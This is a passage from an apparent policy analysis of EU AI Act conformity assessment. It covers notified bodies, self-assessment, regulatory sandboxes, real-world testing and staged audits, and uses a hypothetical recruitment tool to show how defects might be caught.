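**Products that need no outside check.** AI in a Section A product is high-risk only if the product's own law requires outside assessment. If that law lets the manufacturer assess the product itself, the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to the AI inside it, however risky it is. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that simple Class I medical devices fall outside the high-risk category because their manufacturers certify them. Jacobs and colleagues object that the product laws mostly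 predate the use of AI in the products they cover, and that adding AI can make a product more dangerous. The Omnibus left the rule in place.

The researchers' most serious example is custom-made medical devices. Even those in Class III, the highest risk class, need no outside assessment unless they are implantable. This exemption could cover custom-made software that informs a diagnosis where a mistake could kill the patient. The group is probably small, because each custom-made device is made to a prescription for a particular patient, but the researchers expect AI to be useful for this kind of personalised medicine.

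The rules for medical devices may change again. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving their AI requirements out of the AI Act and into device law. The Omnibus kept the devices in Section A.

Jacobs and colleagues cite machinery law as a partial remedy because it requires outside assessment of safety components that use self-evolving machine learning. However, Article 43(3) no longer applies to machinery because machinery is now in Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law, and these must reflect Article 17. But the Omnibus requires the Commission to put them in the annex on health and safety requirements, and doesn't mention the assessment procedures.

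According to the researchers' table, makers of these components can choose type examination with internal production control, unit verification, or full quality assurance. The problem the Omnibus solved for lifts may therefore persist for industrial robots. Depending on how the Commission writes the new requirements, one manufacturer could avoid an audit of its organisation and another an examination of the AI itself.

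Some product laws, including the one on toys, let manufacturers avoid outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. On a strict reading of Article 6, AI in such a toy would not be high-risk, because outside assessment isn't compulsory. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading because Article 43(3) contains a rule for high-risk products whose manufacturers use this option, and the rule would otherwise have no purpose. The Omnibus supports their view, since it refers to high-risk products whose manufacturers rely on harmonised standards.

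These manufacturers may skip the notified body only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements in Section 2, and most of these standards and specifications don't exist yet. Under a new sentence in the same paragraph, a manufacturer doesn't have to choose outside assessment just because its product contains high-risk AI. The two rules are hard to reconcile while the standards are missing. It is also unclear from the paragraph who audits the quality management system if no notified body takes part.

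### How many notified bodies there are

An organisation that wants to become a notified body under the AI Act applies to the notifying authority of its member state. The authority checks the applicant's competence and independence, then notifies the Commission and the other member states. The Omnibus added a list of 22 codes that define what each body may assess. For example, a body assessing the call-centre software would need the code for emotion recognition and probably the one for signal and audio data.

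Under *Article 35*, the European Commission must publish an up-to-date list of designated bodies. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published figure for designations under the AI Act, and the number is probably zero or very small. After negotiators agreed on the Omnibus, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote that designation could begin only after further implementing acts at EU and national level, possibly in early 2027.

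Team-NB represents firms that would do the work, so it has an interest in quick designations, but its estimate fits the slow progress in the member states. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Germany's law, which made the federal network regulator responsible for market surveillance, took effect only on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

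The most obvious candidates for outside assessors are organisations that already assess other products. HealthAI's *Translating the EU AI Act into Action* (2026) counts 51 notified bodies under the medical devices regulation in October 2025 and notes that they would have to demonstrate additional competencies for the AI Act. At a conference panel covered by RAPS, Koen Cobbaert of the manufacturer Philips said that only 20 of the 44 notified bodies in Team-NB were interested in doing this work. A speaker from BSI, a notified body, cited the lack of guidance and the difficulty of finding competent staff. Team-NB had already warned in October 2025 that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*).

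The Omnibus includes several measures to speed up designation. A body can make a single application under the AI Act and a product law, if that law allows it, and one AI Act designation covers all the Section A laws for which the body is designated. In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission also planned guidelines on designation and on the competences assessors need.

Bodies already designated under a Section A law may assess high-risk AI in products covered by that law before they have an AI Act designation. They may do so only if their existing designation included a check of their independence, integrity, competence and staff against the AI Act's rules. They must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

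It isn't clear whether they keep their power after that date. Article 43(3) sets a deadline only for applying, but Recital 18 describes the power itself as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would then end about six months before the duties for products begin on 2 August 2028. On that reading, a lift manufacturer could get an early assessment in 2027 but might have no authorised assessor in spring 2028 if the designations were late. Recitals are not binding, so the reading of the article that lets the power continue seems more likely to prevail.

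The temporary power doesn't cover biometric systems, because it applies only to assessments under product laws. The duties for biometric systems also start eight months earlier, on 2 December 2027. The maker of the call-centre software therefore depends on new designations. If there are none by then, it can lawfully launch its product only if the missing standards or common specifications are available and allow it to use internal control.

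### Systems that the Commission assesses

Under the new Article 75(1e), the Commission is responsible for the outside assessment of a high-risk system if Article 43 requires one and the AI Office supervises the system. The AI Office supervises, for example, most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. A large AI laboratory that built the call-centre software on its own language model would therefore have to apply to the Commission.

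The Commission must delegate the assessment to a designated notified body, which acts on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

A laboratory that sold a recruitment tool built on its own model would use internal control, as the hypothetical company does. The AI Office would supervise the tool after release but would not assess it beforehand.

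### The case for letting providers assess themselves

The developers of a system know it better than anyone else. They have seen its failures, know which data they left out, and can examine the code at any time. An outside assessor has to learn all this from documents, within a limited budget. Self-assessment also makes it clear who is to blame if a system turns out not to comply.

Supporters of outside assessment can accept all of this and still want an outside body, because people who know about a weakness may not be willing to report it. The people who know the recruitment tool best may also have bonuses that depend on its launch. The provider also stays responsible for its system after an outside body has assessed it.

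The shortage of qualified assessors is a stronger argument for self-assessment. Recital 125 of the Act justifies self-assessment for most Annex III systems partly by professional certifiers' limited experience with this kind of risk, and restricts outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". A testing firm that knows how to check a lift's brakes may know little about discrimination in recruitment. If 20 notified bodies each had five qualified AI assessors, and each assessor could finish ten assessments a year, together they could handle 1,000 systems a year. If every tool for recruitment, credit scoring and education also needed outside assessment, products that can physically injure people might have to wait longer for theirs.

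Outside assessment is also expensive and slow. A large firm can spread the fee over many customers, but the recruitment company has 35. Compulsory assessment could also delay useful updates, including ones that reduce bias. The expense and possible delay are reasons to limit outside assessment to the systems where it matters most. But the Act chooses systems mainly by area of use, so these reasons don't show that it chose the right ones. A tool that ranks applicants for thousands of employers gets no outside assessment, while a little-used emotion recognition system may need one.

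### The case against

The main objection to self-assessment is the conflict of interest. The recruitment company assesses its own tool, and it earns nothing until it decides that the tool complies. A dishonest company could lie, but honest staff who have worked on a product for two years may also be too ready to accept a borderline result.

Defenders of the system reply that authorities can inspect products on sale and fine providers that break the rules. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. If the recruitment company has a turnover of €5 million, it risks at most €150,000. If the authority inspects one tool in a hundred each year and the company is certain to fail an inspection, its expected fine is at most €1,500 a year, much less than a good bias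 test is likely to cost.

An order to withdraw the tool would hurt the company far more than the fine, and customers might sue. But these risks deter the company only if someone is likely to discover the problem. Rejected applicants don't see the ranking, and it may be that no single employer has enough applicants to detect a difference between groups.

Self-assessment also doesn't require anyone independent to test the system. If the developers all overlook a problem, such as a test set with hardly any older applicants, the system can still pass all three checks in Annex VI. Companies can hire an outside tester, but those that most need one are probably the least likely to do so.

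A notified body also has a conflict of interest, because its income comes from the companies it assesses. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with providers. Providers can choose among notified bodies, so a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one. Experience with medical devices suggests that this risk is real.

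Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and may not take part in developing high-risk systems or offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. Annex VII requires a provider to declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. A provider can try another body after a refusal, but Article 45 requires notified bodies to inform one another of the certificates they refuse. Notifying authorities can restrict or withdraw a body's designation.

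Jacobs and colleagues consider the competence requirements adequate. Most assessments call for an accreditation standard meant for bodies that certify products. Where the standard for auditors of management systems applies instead, auditors must also know the product. The researchers' employer accredits such bodies, so their favourable view of accreditation is unsurprising. Even a competent body still has a financial incentive to keep a customer.

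Two arrangements in the Act weaken the assessor's incentive to please the provider. For biometric systems used by the police, a public authority does the assessment. For systems under the AI Office, the provider pays but applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body. Extending either arrangement to all outside assessments would require many more public staff or an office to distribute the work, and authorities are already struggling to get the existing system running.

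Even an assessor with a financial interest in the outcome would add something to internal control, because it would have to read the recruitment company's file, give reasons for its decision and risk losing its designation. The company might also prepare more carefully if it knew an outsider would ask about the 61%.

### The power to extend outside assessment

The Commission can change the procedure for recruitment tools without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it adopt delegated acts that apply Annex VII "or parts thereof" to systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III. It could, for example, require a notified body to examine the test results of recruitment tools but let the provider assess its own quality management system.

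The Commission must take into account how well internal control prevents or reduces risks, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, which they can extend by another three. Under the amended Article 97, the Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

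An early extension is unlikely. Providers don't have to use internal control until December 2027, and evidence of how well it works will take at least a year or two more. Much of that evidence will have to come from market surveillance, because providers don't publish their own assessments.

The condition on capacity could also delay an extension of outside assessment indefinitely. Testing firms have little reason to train specialists in recruitment software while no law requires their services, and the Commission may then decide that there are too few specialists to make outside assessment mandatory. Firms cannot currently be designated for this work, because none of the 22 codes covers points 2 to 8 of Annex III. The Commission can add codes by delegated act, and adding them well before it extends outside assessment would give firms a reason to start hiring.

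## Whether the checks reach a system during development

The system is usually finished or nearly finished when an assessor opens the technical documentation. The provider has already decided what the system optimises for, collected the data and trained the model, and these decisions are the hardest to reverse. The recruitment company can reword a screen in a day, but it would have to start again if it needed to replace the recruiters' decisions it used as training labels.

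A law can affect a system during development by requiring the provider to do certain work, by requiring it to record that work, or by having an outsider examine the unfinished system. The AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to do the work and keep the record, but it rarely provides for an outside examination at this stage.

Several of the Act's requirements govern how providers build a system. Under Article 10, the provider must develop a trained system on data sets that meet the quality criteria, and under Articles 13 and 14 it must design and develop the system so that people can interpret and oversee it. Article 9(8) requires tests "as appropriate" throughout development and, in any event, before release. This wording largely lets the provider decide how many early tests to run. A provider that tested only its final version could argue that earlier tests would not have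 been appropriate.

### The exclusion for development work

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the system goes on the market or into service. According to Recital 25, the exclusion does not affect the duty to comply if the work leads to a product. A provider therefore becomes answerable for its development work only when it releases the system.

If the recruitment company trains a version on badly biased data in January 2028 and abandons it in March, it has not breached the AI Act. But if it releases that version in June, it has to show that the January data met the requirements of Article 10. Other EU law applies throughout, so the company needs a lawful basis for using applicants' CVs even in a prototype it never sells.

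The exclusion in Article 2(8) protects experiments, most of which never affect anyone. It also leaves authorities with no general power under the Act to inspect an unfinished system. The exclusion's only exception is testing in real-world conditions, for example on people applying for actual jobs.

Article 11 requires only that the technical documentation exist before release and sets no date for starting it. The table shows what this means at each stage.

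| Stage | What the provider must do | What trace it leaves | Who outside the company can see it before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Define the intended purpose and identify foreseeable risks | Design choices, assumptions and risk management records | Nobody, unless the provider joins a sandbox |
| Data | Check the data's origin, suitability, gaps and possible bias | Descriptions of the data sets and of how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them | Nobody, unless the provider joins a sandbox |
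| Training | Follow its own procedures for development and quality control, and test as appropriate | Development steps, software versions, computing resources | Nobody, unless the provider joins a sandbox |
| Validation | Test against metrics and thresholds it has already defined | Test logs, signed and dated reports | The sandbox authority, or the market surveillance authority if the provider tests in real-world conditions |
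| Release | Complete the file, the assessment, the declaration and any registration | The declaration, the CE marking and any database entry | A notified body, if the procedure requires one |

Companies that already hold a notified body's certificate are a partial exception, because the body's auditors visit them periodically. If the maker of the call-centre software is building its second version when the auditors come to check on the first, they may see the new version unfinished. Notified bodies do not make these visits to providers that use internal control.

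### Whether the prospect of an assessment improves early work

Even an assessment at the very end could improve the early stages. The argument has four steps:

1. Providers know during development that they will have to pass an assessment.
2. They therefore test early and keep records as they go.
3. Early tests find defects.
4. Providers correct the defects they find.

The recruitment company can know during development that the checks will apply, because Annex III names recruitment and the date of the duties is fixed. The developer of the general office assistant that the supermarket chain sets up to rank applicants had no high-risk use in mind, and the chain may learn that it has become a provider only after development is over. Even a well-informed company under internal control expects to be examined by its own staff, which is easier to face than an examination by outsiders.

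A company that knows about the assessment can still build for 18 months and write the file in the last three weeks. A language model can now turn code and old messages into a tidy account of design decisions. A file written this late may describe the finished system accurately, but it is a poor guide to why the company chose one design over another, and it will probably omit the versions that failed. An assessor could check for late writing by comparing the dates of the test reports with the company's version control history. Under internal control, no outsider has to make that comparison before release.

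The third step is strongest for data. The company can count the applications from each country in an afternoon, before it trains anything. But a test finds only what somebody has thought to measure. The tool's poor results for people with long career breaks, for example, appear only when the company reports that group separately. Other defects, such as the recruiters' habit of stopping at the first page, don't exist until there is a tool to use.

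Correction is the weakest step. Article 9(5) requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, then to control those it cannot eliminate, and to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The recruitment company dealt with its tool's poor results for people with long career breaks by telling recruiters to read those applications themselves. Collecting more of these applications and retraining the tool might take four months, so a company with a launch date will be tempted to write a one-sentence instruction instead. It may also prefer not to run the test, because a written record of a known defect is awkward if an authority later asks for the file.

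All four steps have to hold, so modest doubts about each add up. If each step held for 80% of the providers that had reached it, all four would hold for about 41% of providers (0.8⁴). These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones until the duties begin. After December 2027, authorities could collect some evidence by recording how long before release each provider ran its first bias test and what the provider changed as a result.

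The argument is most convincing for an organised company that knows its product is high-risk. But such a company would probably have tested early anyway, so the prospect of an assessment may change its behaviour the least.

### When bad training data means starting again

Annex VII expressly requires a provider to return to an earlier stage in one case. If the notified body refuses a certificate because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before it can apply again. For the call-centre company, this could double the time needed to get a certificate. Suppose it spends four months recording and labelling calls, two months training the software and three months testing it. The notified body takes another three months and then refuses, because hardly any of the recorded speakers are over 60. If every stage takes as long the second time, the company gets its certificate two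 years after it started. Someone who read the recording plan in the first month could have pointed out the gap immediately.

The size of that loss gives the company a good reason to check its data early, and it cannot overrule the outside body that makes the decision. The anticipation argument is therefore stronger for systems that need a notified body. The recruitment company assesses its own system, so if its data are inadequate, the company itself has to decide that the system fails.

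The rule is also difficult to apply to bought-in models. If the fault lies in the data another firm used to train the underlying model, the call-centre company can't retrain that model. It might have to switch to another, or show that its own further training has solved the problem.

### Regulatory sandboxes

An AI regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a public authority supervises a company's work on an AI system for a limited time before release. Under the amended Article 57, every member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. Member states can share a sandbox or join an existing one. The AI Office may also open its own for the systems it supervises.

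The procedure runs as follows:

1. The provider applies. The Commission's common rules must ensure that the authority decides within three months and that small and medium-sized firms pay nothing, apart from exceptional costs.
2. The provider and the authority agree a sandbox plan, which sets out objectives, conditions, methods and a timetable.
3. The provider develops, trains or tests its system while the authority gives guidance and helps to identify risks. If the system uses personal data, the data protection authority takes part.
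4. The provider must mitigate any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that comes to light. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can suspend the testing or the provider's participation.
5. The authority writes an exit report on the activities and results. On request, it also certifies in writing what the provider successfully completed.

In a sandbox, an outside authority can see an unfinished system and can stop work on it there, but joining is voluntary. The provider can later submit the exit report as evidence in its conformity assessment. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take it "positively into account" and speed up their procedures to a reasonable extent.

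In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) questions whether companies will find sandboxes attractive. Completing one creates no presumption of conformity, the authority cannot relax the rules while a company takes part, and companies may worry about confidentiality. A provider that follows harmonised standards gets the presumption without showing an unfinished product to the authority that will later supervise it.

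Two provisions make participation somewhat more attractive. Authorities may not fine a participant for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith, although it must still compensate anyone it harms. Article 59 allows some participants to reuse personal data they collected for another purpose, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health, the environment, transport and public services. A commercial recruitment tool would probably not qualify.

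Other regulatory sandboxes can be more generous and allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The article reports that on 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general.

A sandbox authority also advises companies that it or a sister authority may later have to police. An official who has spent six months helping to improve a recruitment tool may find it hard to conclude that the tool should not go on sale. National differences could make this worse. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, warns that providers might deliberately choose the less stringent sandboxes.

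The Commission has to set common rules to limit such differences. The rules were still a draft in March 2026, when the European Data Protection Supervisor commented on them (EDPS, 2026). The Omnibus has since added sandbox governance to the subjects they must cover.

The timetable is also tight. If a sandbox opened on the last permitted day and the recruitment company applied at once, the company might wait until 2 November 2027 for an answer. The duties for its tool begin a month later. A sandbox stay that started in November could influence the next version of the tool, but would have little effect on the version the company planned to sell in December.

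### Results of the first pilots

Spain ran the EU's first AI sandbox as a pilot from April 2025 to June 2026. The Spanish supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reported that Spanish companies were receiving training and advice for twelve high-risk systems. In *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation reported that the programme received 44 applications and that 11 systems completed it.

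Participants began with training and advice on the law. They then analysed and adapted their systems, and the programme ended with a check of whether those systems complied with the AI Act. That sequence is close to what supporters of early checks want, because the companies changed their systems before the final check. The pilot also produced the technical guides that AESIA has published for other providers.

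The ministry's announcement gives no figures for defects found, changes made or systems that failed a requirement at the first attempt, and it doesn't state how far each system had been developed when it entered the pilot. The pilot therefore shows that an authority can take a small group of companies through the whole procedure in about 14 months, but not how much their systems improved. The participants volunteered and were then selected, so they were probably more willing to cooperate than an average provider.

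A German pilot produced mainly organisational results. It used two cases to find out what companies expect from a sandbox, which services it should offer and how to organise it. ZEVEDI (2026), a German research centre on digitalisation, stresses the need for clear selection criteria, because a sandbox is meant for exemplary new developments. Selecting such cases makes sense if the aim is to learn about the law, but it makes sandboxes less useful for finding common defects in ordinary products.

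Financial regulators have run sandboxes since 2016, but Ahern still finds little empirical research on whether they work. Some studies link them to higher investment in financial technology firms. This suggests that investors like the reduced legal risk, but it does not show that the products are safer. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time and directly help only the companies that get in.

If all 27 member states matched Spain's pace, they would take about 300 systems through their sandboxes in 14 months. In August 2025, 16 of the 27 had not yet communicated any plans, according to figures Marcelin takes from Ahern. Marcelin also cites researchers who have studied sandbox design and say that a system in early development needs different support from one that is almost finished. A programme with one fixed timetable would suit only some of its participants.

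### Testing on real people before release

Outside a sandbox, an authority can learn about an unfinished system when the provider seeks approval to test it in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such testing for systems listed in Annex III, and the Omnibus extended this to AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I. The provider needs approval from the market surveillance authority of the country where it will run the test.

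The provider submits a testing plan that describes the aims, methods, places, people and duration. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved only where national law provides for tacit approval. Elsewhere, the provider has to wait for an authorisation. The main safeguards are these:

- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, with one possible extension of six months.
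- Participants give informed consent in advance. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and can have their personal data deleted.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output.
- The provider registers the test, reports serious incidents and notifies the authority of the final outcome.
- The authority can carry out unannounced inspections, on site or remotely.

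Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent rule where asking for consent would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

The recruitment company's trials with 24 recruiters were ordinary development work, which Article 2(8) excludes from the Act, if the vacancies were invented or had closed long before. If real people had applied and might have missed out on a job because of the ranking, the company would have needed an approved plan and the applicants' consent.

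Consent is difficult in recruitment because an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse, even if the company promises that refusal has no consequences. Those who do refuse may also differ from the rest. If an experimental tool works worst for people with long career breaks, and they are also the most reluctant to let it rank them, the test will include too few of them.

The rule on reversing outputs creates another problem, because a recruiter cannot easily take back a rejection once someone else has started the job. The company could avoid this by having recruiters choose their shortlist before they see the tool's ranking, then compare the two. That protects the applicants, but it doesn't show how the tool influences a recruiter who sees the ranking from the start.

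For products under Section B of Annex I, such as vehicles and aircraft, the new Article 60a lets member states decide whether to allow real-world testing. A state that allows it must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before implementing it, and require a testing plan agreed with the competent authority. The framework must include most of the safeguards in Article 60, but the list in the text the European Union published in July 2026 omits the condition that people can reverse or disregard the system's output, possibly because an emergency stop can't be undone.

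An authority learns less about a system from real-world testing than from a sandbox. It receives the test plan, reports of any serious incidents and the outcome, and it can inspect the system, but Article 60 doesn't require it to examine the training data or design choices. With tacit approval, a test may go ahead even if nobody at the authority has read the plan. No results appear to have been published yet from tests under either article.

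### capAI, a review by the provider at every stage

In 2022, Luciano Floridi, Matthias Holweg and colleagues proposed capAI, a procedure for assessing AI systems under the Commission's original draft of the AI Act. It divides a system's life into design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. At each stage, the organisation works through an internal review protocol, answers questions about the system and names the people responsible.

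At the design stage, the organisation records the system's purpose and the values it should respect. The development stage covers the data and the model, and the evaluation stage covers testing and the decision to deploy. Later stages cover monitoring, complaints and shutdown. The organisation keeps the protocol internal unless it chooses to disclose it. A short data sheet goes to the EU database, and a public scorecard summarises the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

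The main difference between capAI and the internal control procedure in Annex VI is timing. Under capAI, the provider answers questions before each stage ends, whereas under internal control it compares a finished file with the law. If staff fill in the capAI protocol at the time, it preserves reasons and rejected options they would otherwise forget. But capAI does not add an outside examiner during development, and a company that is behind schedule can fill in all the forms in the last week, as it can with the technical documentation.

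The proposal also predates the final Act by two years. A provider using it today would need to update the questions, especially on third-party language models.

### Staged audits of aircraft software

Aviation authorities involve the outside assessor much earlier. DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, was published in 2011 and sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, 30 of them verified by someone independent of the work, while level D has to meet 26 and level E none.

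Staged reviews by the authority are not part of DO-178C itself. They come from regulators' guidance on how to check that a developer is following it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes four:

| Review | Usual timing | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | When most of the plans are complete | Plans for development, verification and quality assurance |
| Development | When at least half of the requirements, design and code is complete | Whether the work follows the plans, and whether the code traces back to requirements |
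| Verification | When at least half of the verification and testing data is complete | Test cases, results and coverage of the code |
| Final | When the software is ready for approval | Remaining problems and the final version |

The development review takes place while half the work is still to come. If reviewers find that engineers are writing code without clear requirements, the developer can do the remaining half properly and repair what is already written. The authority does not attend every review of every project. Depending on the software level and the developer's record, it may review documents from its own offices or delegate the task to authorised engineers, some of whom work for the manufacturer.

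Staged reviews can also fail if reviewers do not receive complete, up-to-date information after an early review. In 2019, a panel of aviation authorities examined the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes involving MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. The panel found that MCAS had changed during the project without Boeing updating the certification documents to match, and that Boeing had never presented it to the FAA in those documents as a complete, integrated function.

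Only part of the aviation approach transfers to AI. Aircraft engineers can trace a line of conventional code to the requirement it fulfils, but nobody can do that with the billions of learned parameters in a language model. Reviewers of an AI system would have to look at the data, the labels and the test plan instead. These also exist before the product is finished, so reviews could still take place during development, as they do in aviation.

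### What each model would have caught in the recruitment tool

The table compares the two models with internal control on the defects in the hypothetical tool, assuming that everyone does the work honestly and on time.

| Defect | Internal control | capAI | Staged outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels copy past recruiters' decisions | Visible in the file once the tool is finished | Staff record the choice at the design stage | Reviewers can question it before training |
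| 74% of the applications come from Germany and Austria | Visible in the file, but correcting it means retraining | Staff notice it when they describe the data | Reviewers can ask for more data while collection continues |
| A bias test with 800 applicants is too small | Visible if the examiner does the calculation | Visible at the evaluation stage | Reviewers can check the sample size in the test plan |
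| Only 61% accuracy for people with long career breaks | Visible if the company measured it | Visible if the company measured it | Reviewers can ask for more groups |
| Recruiters rarely look beyond the first page | Visible if the company ran a trial | Visible if the company ran a trial | Reviewers can require a trial before release |

capAI would mainly have brought the discoveries forward. Its questions about purpose would probably have made someone write down, before training, that the tool predicts recruiters' decisions and not performance in the job. The company would still have decided for itself whether that was acceptable. With staff appraisals from only 3 of its 35 customers, it might well have gone ahead.

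An outside reviewer could have rejected the plan or required better data before accepting it. The planning review would have been the most valuable because it comes before the company spends anything on training, while the labels, the choice of countries and the size of the test can still change. It is less certain that a reviewer would have caught the career-break problem. One with recruitment experience might have asked about it, but another might have checked only sex and age.

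Outside reviews at four points would be expensive for a tool with two releases a year, since the company would have eight reviews annually if every release went through all four. If each review took half as much work as a full assessment, the 20 notified bodies in the earlier example, which could manage 1,000 assessments a year, could cover only 500 releases. Early reviewers can also become advisers, a role that Article 31 restricts.

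A cheaper compromise would be one outside review of the labels, data and test plan before the first training run, repeated only when one of them changes substantially. This would cover the decisions that are hardest to reverse and exempt routine updates. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend all or part of Annex VII to more systems, but the Commission probably couldn't use it to introduce this review, because Annex VII relies on technical documentation that already contains test results. A compulsory review before training would therefore need new legislation. Until then, a provider that wants one can apply to a sandbox or pay an independent expert to read its plan.

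## What a passed assessment proves and how long it holds

The CE marking on the recruitment tool proves that the company has declared the tool compliant and accepted legal responsibility for that declaration. If a notified body assessed the system, the marking also means that outsiders examined the file and agreed that the system complies. Customers can recognize these systems because Article 48 requires the notified body's identification number to follow the marking and to appear in any advertising that mentions the marking.

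The marking does not prove in either case that a system is safe or fair. Under Article 82, if a market surveillance authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must order the provider or another responsible business to remove the danger.

### The steps from a CE marking to a safe system

An employer who concludes from the marking that the tool treats applicants well is making six assumptions. The provider assesses the tool through internal control, which involves no notified body, so the third column shows what one would add.

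| Assumption | Support under internal control | Support from a notified body | How it could fail for the recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file is complete | The provider checks its own file | An outsider reads the file and can demand more evidence | The tool translates Polish CVs before scoring them, and no test covers the translation |
| Its statements are true | The provider compares the file with its own development process | The outsider can inspect the data and premises and, as a last resort, the model | The tool deletes applicants' names but leaves email addresses that contain them |
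| The tests measure what matters | The provider justifies its own metrics | The outsider can reject the tests and run others | The 78% measures agreement with past recruiters, not performance in the job |
| The thresholds are acceptable | The provider's judgement | The outsider's judgement | A court decides that a ratio of 0.8 between women's and men's selection rates is too low |
| Customers use the system as the provider tested it | Instructions for use and later monitoring | The same, plus any conditions on the certificate | An employer interviews far fewer people than the first page holds |
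| The system has not changed | The provider's own procedure for changes | A duty to report changes, and periodic audits | The supplier updates the language model without notice |

A notified body helps most in checking whether the file is true and the tests were well chosen, because it can examine the data and order new measurements. It may also notice gaps that Annex IV does not mention. For example, the annex has no entry for the languages a system handles, but Punzi and colleagues' questions for developers include which languages a recruitment tool supports and how the developer checked any translation.

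A notified body adds less on thresholds, because the law gives it no figure to apply. It can only replace the provider's judgement with its own, though it has less to gain from the launch. A cited harmonised standard would not settle the thresholds permanently either, because Article 79 lists shortcomings in such standards among the reasons for non-compliance that an authority may report.

A good test result may no longer hold when the conditions of use change, even if everything in the file is correct. In the company's bias test, 30% of men and 25% of women reached the first page, a ratio of 0.83. An employer with too many applications might interview only from the very top of the list, which 5% of men reach. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, the test percentages imply that the two averages differ by about 0.15 standard deviations. With that gap, only 3.6%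 of women reach the very top, and the ratio falls to 0.73.

Although nobody has altered the tool, it now misses the company's threshold of 0.8. An assessor would have found this only by testing several cut-offs. The company could run those tests with little effort and state in the instructions how far down the list recruiters need to read.

### Fundamental rights

The company can measure some threats to applicants' rights before release, for example by comparing selection rates between groups. Other threats arise only in use, because the employer writes the job description and decides how many people to interview and how long recruiters have for each list. According to Recital 9 of the Omnibus, harmful bias can also result from deployers' actions.

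Whether a difference between groups is lawful may also depend on the job. Women take more long career breaks than men, so a tool that marks applicants down for such breaks may discriminate indirectly. EU law allows a neutral-looking criterion that disadvantages one sex if the employer can justify it objectively. A payroll department might be able to justify preferring recent experience because tax rules change every year, but a supermarket hiring people to fill shelves probably could not. The tool scores breaks the same way for both employers, so the same 61% could be lawful for one and unlawful for the other. The provider has to sign its declaration without knowing which employers will buy the tool.

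Scholars disagree about how well product law can protect rights under these conditions. Punzi and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Almada and Petit, write that some features of product safety regimes are hard to reconcile with preventing violations of fundamental rights. In a related objection, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argued in 2024 that the Act conflates trustworthy systems with systems whose risks are acceptable. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks to an acceptable level, but an applicant has a right not to suffer discrimination even if the tool discriminates only rarely.

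The case for product law is that it makes providers build protection in from the start, which Punzi and colleagues call the "by design" approach, citing work by Cleynenbreugel and by Hildebrandt. If training on past recruiters' decisions biases a hiring tool, the employer using it cannot remove that bias, so the provider has to deal with it during development.

Pre-release checks suit harms that come from the data and the model, but they are a poor way to judge how a particular employer hires. Punzi and colleagues call meeting the technical requirements only "a first level of conformity" and say the rest depends on the organisation that uses the system and on employment and anti-discrimination law. Article 27 does not require most private employers to assess the impact on fundamental rights, so no second assessment covers their use of the system. A rejected applicant can still sue the employer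 for discrimination, and the CE marking is not in itself a defence.

### Which changes require a new assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the provider only updates copies that customers already use. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alters the intended purpose.

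The definition of "substantial modification" leaves it unclear which changes count. It covers changes by which compliance "is affected", while Recital 128 covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The recital is not binding, but its wording would include far more updates. It is also unclear whether a change that only improves compliance counts.

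The definition contains no figure either. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a language model that recommended urgent medical care in 29.0% of test cases before an update and 10.8% after it. Even for a drop this large, the report leaves it to a legal decision whether a new assessment is necessary.

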